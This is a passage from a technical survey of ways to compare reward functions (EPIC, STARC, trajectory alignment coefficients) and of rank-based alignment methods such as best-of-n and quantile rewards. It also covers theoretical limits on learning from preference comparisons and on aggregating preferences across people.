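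Gleave and colleagues prove that as a reward's distance from the true reward goes to zero, so does the regret, meaning the true return lost by optimising that reward instead of the true one. This holds even in environments with different transition probabilities, as long as the chosen steps cover what the optimal policies do. Their bound on the regret is very loose because it contains the factor $16K/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ measures how well the chosen steps cover those policies. With 10 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and uniform coverage, that factor could reach 640,000.

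In practice EPIC was more informative than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards for a simulated maze, trained policies on them, and measured the policies' true return in that maze and in one with the wall moved. AIRL in the table stands for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
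|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to defeat such measures. It matches the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The distances in the table were computed from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Mirage's distance was only 0.02 when computed from random behaviour alone, which seldom reaches the spot, and almost zero when computed from expert behaviour alone. Benchmarks of reward models have the same weakness.

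### STARC

EPIC ignores the environment's transition probabilities, so it assigns a positive distance to the two room rewards above, although they rank all policies alike in the original building. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, that removes this difference as well. One way to do so is to pick any policy $\pi$ and replace the reward with

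$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $\tau$ gives the transition probabilities and $V^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $R$. This is the exact advantage of action $a$ over the policy's usual behaviour. Shaping cancels in it, and averaging over $S'$ removes any redistribution. The second stage divides the result by its size, which removes scale, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

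A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small worst case and a large distance guarantees a large one. Worst-case regret here is the largest loss in true return from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the other reward, divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. EPIC offers neither guarantee for regret measured this way. Its bound grows with the size of the reward values, which may be large even when all policies have nearly the same return.

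However, each STARC distance applies to only one environment. The two room rewards are at distance zero in the first building but lead to different actions in the second, so someone who expects the environment to change may prefer EPIC.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with the regret between optimal policies, and the version of STARC above had a correlation of 0.86. Estimating the distances from samples worked less well. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, when it should have been 0, and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The estimates ranked the four rewards tested in a sensible order, but the values themselves meant little.

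Neither distance depends on the optimiser. Both are zero between the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0), even though these rewards have different optimal policies under a fixed KL penalty.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions, but usually no one has written down the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead compares a reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories. It is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. Without ties, it equals the number of pairs the two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

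In the driving example, suppose the person would rather stay parked than risk a 10% chance of a crash. With a crash at −50, the reward reverses that one pair out of six, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a crash at −200, it is 1. If the person ranks only the three certain trajectories, both rewards score 1. Two rewards get the same coefficient whenever they order the chosen items alike, so a difference in gaps can change it only if those items include gambles.

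Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, the potentials of the starting states could reverse a comparison.

Unlike the two distances, the coefficient comes with no bound on regret, so experiments have to show how well it predicts policies. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent that must find food and water on a small grid. They could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better policy in 65% of their choices, compared with 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient.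 However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

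## Methods that use only the ranking, and what rankings leave out

The size of the differences between rewards may reflect careless labelling or the length of training as much as anyone's preferences, so one option is to ignore it. Best-of-n, quantile rewards and some win-rate objectives use a reward only to rank responses, so all rewards with the same ranking produce the same policy. These methods still need a scale, which they take from the reference policy. This works well if rewards have a similar spread on every prompt, but it can fail badly if a few prompts matter far more than the rest.

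### Best-of-n

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and we draw two responses and keep the one with the higher reward. We keep A if at least one of the two is A, which has probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. We keep C only if both are C, which has probability 1/9. That leaves 3/9 for B. These probabilities are the same under the rewards (2, 1, 0), (12, 11, 10), (4, 2, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) and (2, 0.1, 0).

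In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward always picks the sampled response with the highest true reward, so no other reward can do better on the same samples. With a policy gradient, however, training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow.

This guarantee compares rewards at a fixed $n$. It doesn't mean that best-of-n gets the most out of a given KL divergence. If ties are rare, best-of-n changes the probability of a response from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to

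$$n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(x,y)^{n-1},$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the response's quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the two agree if $r$ equals $\beta(n-1)\log q$ plus a constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that they agree exactly in no other case, assuming that no two responses tie.

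Best-of-n thus behaves like training with a KL penalty on a reward with different gaps. In the running example, the penalty with $\beta = 1$ gives the same policy as best-of-2 for rewards of (1.61, 1.10, 0). How much this costs depends on the true gaps. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.16 from the reference policy here, and the table compares its gain in average reward with the largest gain possible at that divergence:

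| True rewards | Gain from best-of-2 | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.444 | 0.455 | 98% |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 0.444 | 0.471 | 94% |
| (2, 0.1, 0) | 0.444 | 0.544 | 82% |

Best-of-2 does worst in the last row because it produces B a third of the time, although B is hardly better than C.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a harder example, in which the best of three responses has a probability of only 5% and by far the highest reward. Best-of-n stays clearly below the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until $n$ reaches about 50. The paper's remedy is to draw $n$ responses and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. As $n$ grows, the result approaches the optimal policy for a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But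 unlike best-of-n, this method depends on the gaps between rewards. With two draws and $\lambda = 1$, it produces A 47% of the time under (2, 1, 0) and 42% under (2, 1.9, 0).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the KL divergence per token between the policies produced by best-of-n and KL-constrained training goes to zero as responses get longer. Their proof assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring tokens, which is not how reward models usually work. It also assumes that $n$ grows exponentially with length, which is the practical obstacle. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the divergence of 9.8 in the P3O experiments would take at least 49,000 draws for every prompt.

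### Training on ranks

A policy gradient can also work from ranks if the reward is first converted. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reward with the response's quantile $q(x,y)$, counting ties as half, and calls the result the calibrated reward. In the running example, it is 0.83 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward leaves the quantile unchanged, because the quantile depends only on which of two rewards is larger. The optimiser therefore receives identical numbers from all order-equivalent rewards, so both the whole course of training and the optimum are the same. With $\beta = 1/3$, the optimal policy produces A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9% under all five versions of the reward.

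The average quantile of a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. Training on quantiles with a KL penalty therefore maximises the win rate directly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had proposed such an objective as a special case of a more general one, which applies an increasing function to the probability of winning and averages the result. The general objective becomes ordinary RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model if the function is the log-odds, and the win rate if it is the identity. A response that always wins has infinite log-odds but a win probability of only 1, so with the identity the KL penalty still limits the policy even when labels are unanimous. The optimal policy can then raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference policy.

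Win rates ignore the gaps between rewards only if the judge always picks the response with the higher reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define win rates by how often people choose a response, which depends on the gaps. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, the average chances that A, B and C are chosen over a reference response are 70%, 50% and 30% under rewards of (2, 1, 0), but 64%, 61% and 25% under (2, 1.9, 0).

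Balashankar and colleagues estimated the quantiles from 100 reference responses per prompt, drawn before training. With 95% probability, all the estimates for a given prompt are within 0.14 of the true quantiles. A response that beats all 100 gets a score of 1, however good it is, so the estimates can't guide a policy that has already moved well beyond the reference.

They first checked a reward model on ten prompts about helpfulness. The same gap in score could mean quite different gaps in rank on different prompts. They then trained PaLM 2 models with PPO and used a larger reward model as the judge. On helpfulness and harmlessness, training on quantiles gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than training on raw rewards or several other methods. On summarisation, it matched the best of them. The main measure counted wins, and training on quantiles also rewards wins,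 so these comparisons don't show how large the improvements were.

A further experiment shows that even methods that use only the ranking can involve a choice of gaps between rewards. Suppose an application will draw four responses and show the user the best one. Training should then give the most weight to the top ranks, so Balashankar and colleagues used $e^{10q}$ as the reward. If an attacker will try a harmful request several times and keep the worst response, the bottom ranks matter most, so they used $-e^{-10q}$. These transformations improved win rates by up to 8% for the best of four summaries and by up to 5% against repeated attacks. In both cases, they chose the gaps based on how people would use the policy, without any new evidence about preferences.

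### A regression on quantiles

Quantiles also solve a technical problem that DPO avoids by working with pairs. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

If we knew $Z(x)$, we could fit a policy to this equation by ordinary regression, one response at a time. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate of $Z(x)$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples, because most of the sum comes from extremely rare responses with very high rewards.

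Quantiles remove the difficulty. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward and the prompt. Then

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1),$$

which is about 2,200 for $\beta = 0.1$. A response at quantile 0.77 should keep its probability. The best response should become ten times as probable, and the worst should become about 2,200 times less probable. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting policy as close to best-of-n with $n = 1/\beta + 1$, here 11.

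They compared their method, QRPO, with DPO, with REBEL (which fits the raw reward gap between two responses) and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length. Each method had the same budget of 225 training runs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Starting model and data | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
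| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. REBEL used the gaps in reward between responses and QRPO didn't, so these gaps apparently didn't help much, at least in the form REBEL used. REBEL also trains on pairs instead of single responses, which could explain part of the difference.

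On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the reward was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise. Matrenok and colleagues found that the resulting policy and the REBEL policy favoured long answers less than the DPO and SimPO policies did. They suggest that DPO and SimPO lose information when they turn rewards into preferences, but QRPO's rewards in this comparison were just as coarse, which complicates that explanation.

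### A scale set by the reference policy

The gap between two quantiles is the share of the reference policy's responses that fall between them, counting half of each of the two responses themselves. Changing the reference policy therefore changes the gaps, even if the rewards stay the same:

| Reference shares of A, B, C | Quantiles of A, B, C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
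| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.78, 0.33, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Quantiles offer some protection against errors in the size of a reward. Rewards of (256, 1, 0) have the same quantiles as (2, 1, 0), so one mistakenly high score can't dominate training. But quantiles also remove real differences in importance. Suppose the reference policy makes a spelling mistake in half its answers to one prompt and gives dangerous medical advice in half its answers to another. On both prompts, the good answers have an average quantile of 0.75 and the bad ones 0.25, so training on quantiles treats the two corrections as equally valuable. GRPO also gives each prompt its own scale, but unlike quantiles, it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards within a group.

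How much this matters depends on how the true rewards are distributed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model in which the reward of every response is an independent draw from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

over the reference policy. Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The same limit holds for error-free comparisons and for Bradley-Terry choices, and with suitably chosen pairs both kinds of data come within a constant factor of it.

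In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train much smaller reward models. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The law fitted both best-of-n and KL-constrained policies, with and without label noise.

In this model, a response's rank nearly determines its reward, so little information is lost by keeping only the ranking. A response at quantile 0.98 is about two standard deviations above average on every prompt. If the standard deviation differs between prompts, the quantile no longer determines how far the response's reward is above average.

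### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof relies on the fact that rankings of responses to the same prompt don't determine how much each prompt matters. Suppose two policies differ on two prompts, with the first policy better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. Two developers agree about every pair of responses to the same prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their error-free comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons returns the same policy for both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other policy.

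Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments to test whether strength of preference matters in practice. In each, they compared DPO with a version that fits numerical differences in value by minimizing squared error.

The first experiment used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which policy was better overall. Training on the labeller's stated payments favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred policy 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. So the order of the responses was usually enough, but the strength of the preferences changed the result in roughly one case in eight.

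The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on labels from a reward model. The numerical version ended with a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. This test favours numerical labels, because they contain the quantity the evaluation measured. DPO received only the sign of each difference in reward, and because the labels had no errors, it couldn't infer the size of a difference from how often the labels were wrong.

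For the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained on the payments that their labellers had stated, and used a language model's judgement of which differences were substantive:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs with a substantive difference | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
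| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments made the model succeed more often on substance and less often on style, but they did not make it right more often overall. The shift is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is modest because both versions were barely better than chance overall.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong policy. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how wrong that policy can be. They treat a pre-trained model as a collection of answering strategies, and later training as a choice of which strategy to use on which prompts. A model can't match every prompt to its ideal strategy, so it must use the same one for many prompts that look alike.

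In one version of their warm-up example, a model has to use one of three strategies on all of three prompts. The last column changes only the value of the careful strategy, from 0.9 to 0.1 on every prompt:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total | Total if careful answers are worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer carefully | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
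| Ask a question first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strategies rank in the same order on each prompt in both cases. If an algorithm chooses direct answers, it misses the best strategy in the first case. If it chooses careful answers, it gets 0.3 instead of 2 in the second. A model that could tell the prompts apart could avoid this problem by using the top-ranked strategy on each.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pre-trained model and any algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons, there are utilities for which the best achievable policy is better than the learned one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited data. The theorem requires many more prompts than strategies or internal categories for prompts, and it describes the worst case, which real tasks may not resemble.

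They argue that reasoning is one such task. Reasoning models often go back over their steps, which is usually unnecessary but sometimes catches an error. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions and, for each, two correct answers, only one of which contained such backtracking. A language model acting as the labeller chose the answer without backtracking for a substantial majority of the questions. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment left out the cases in which backtracking helps by catching an error. In ordinary data, answers with backtracking would win some comparisons by being right. The experiment also didn't test whether training on preferences would make the model reason worse.

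### People who disagree

The same loss occurs when the disagreement is between people instead of prompts. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects labels but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the labeller's identity. They prove that if labellers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot.

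Borda counts can be poor guides to average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This helps the majority slightly but may badly hurt students who can't afford college without a grant. If users could state their utilities reliably, fitting a reward to those numbers by least squares would recover the average utility.

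The order of two responses can also depend on whether labellers compare them with a third. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. If labellers compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher reward, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

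Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the person's own gap in utility multiplied by a number $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

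$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}.$$

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The problem is worse when labellers are careful (large $\kappa$), because their choices then show which response they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. When $\kappa$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their utilities. In the earlier population, 70% of people value a response at 1 relative to the alternative and 30% value it at −4. The response wins 51.7% of comparisons, although its average value is negative. If the same people chose with ten times as much noise, it would win only 48.8%,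 and a reward model would correctly rank it below the alternative.

Gölz and colleagues also compare methods by distortion. Without a limit on KL divergence, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ and at most of order $\kappa^2$. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat on average, has a distortion of about $\kappa/2$ with or without the limit. These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so they don't predict the loss in a typical training run.

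### Reading strength from noise

These results partly support those who defend comparisons. Without noise, the distortion can grow with the number of responses, but with Bradley-Terry noise it stays bounded. Noisy choices carry some information about the gaps between responses, so the impossibility proofs for error-free rankings don't apply directly to ordinary preference data.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise can reveal strength of preference in practice. The noise would have to vary consistently with strength of preference, and someone would have to know how the two are related. Kallus's result weakens the second objection because it doesn't require knowing the shape of the noise, but it still requires the relationship to be the same for every pair.

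A further theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise. Let people choose each option in proportion to its utility $u$, so that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}.$$

The first option then has a 67% chance of being chosen whether the utilities are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100, so we can't tell from the choices that the second decision matters a hundred times as much. The worst-case loss is now at least of order $m$. This is still a Bradley-Terry model, but the reward it recovers is $\log u$, and a policy with a high average $\log u$ may have a low average $u$.

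Defenders of choice frequencies must therefore assume that the noise is equally large, in units of utility, on every prompt. That assumption seems doubtful when comparing a spelling mistake with a medical error, since labellers can spot either one with near certainty. It may be more reasonable for matters of taste, where people hesitate because the options are close in value.

### Asking for strength directly

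Researchers can instead ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another, but they have mostly avoided this because numerical ratings are noisy, tiring to give and hard to calibrate between labellers. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that stating a payment took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response. The payments formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, which is some evidence against gross errors but doesn't establish that someone who writes $6 cares three times as much as someone who writes $2.

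Nobody had to pay, and people often state higher amounts than they would really spend. This does harm when the exaggeration is uneven, for example if labellers overstate the value of safety but not of style. If everyone overstated every payment by the same factor, the best policy would stay the same. Labellers may also exaggerate on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that even plain comparisons give people a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the reward model, and a free choice of numbers could give them more room to do so.

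Adding a few numerical answers to the rankings might be enough to limit distortion. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant if voters also answer some numerical questions, and the number of questions needs to grow only as $(\log m)^2$. Labellers could flag especially poor responses or say how strong a particular preference is. The guarantee assumes that they answer truthfully and on a common scale.

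### Utility and strength of preference

Choices between gambles seem to avoid the problem of unreliable statements, since they yield a cardinal utility without asking anyone for a number. John Harsanyi used such utilities in 1955 to argue for utilitarianism. If individuals' and society's preferences over gambles obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's principles, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

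In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how much anyone gains, and John Weymark later developed the objection. The traveller in the earlier example has a utility of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Going to Bangkok instead of Amsterdam may give the traveller three quarters of the gain that going to Cardiff would. Or it may give only half, and the traveller dislikes risk and so demands good odds before giving up a certain trip to Bangkok. The choices are the same in both cases. We could also square the three utilities and represent the same preferences, provided that we compared gambles by the average square root of the new numbers. Harsanyi's theorem produces a sum of numbers that represent people's attitudes to gambles, and we need a further argument to show that those numbers measure well-being.

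The objection is weak when a single person chooses a policy. A policy is a gamble over responses, so choosing one requires only that person's preferences over gambles, whatever the numbers measure. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because they define the goal as one developer's preferences over models.

Their data come from five people, however, and pooling the data requires comparing those people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. That is true when one constant multiplies the whole reward, but using a different constant for each person can change the pooled result. Suppose one labeller would pay $10 for A over B and another would pay $2 for B over A. On average, A is worth $4 more. If their standard deviations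 are $10 and $1, the adjusted payments are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B comes out ahead. Whether the adjustment is right depends on whether the first labeller is richer or cares more, and we can't tell which from the payments. Gölz and colleagues face the same question when they put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, since their distortion ratios are meaningful only if a gain of 0.5 counts equally for everyone.
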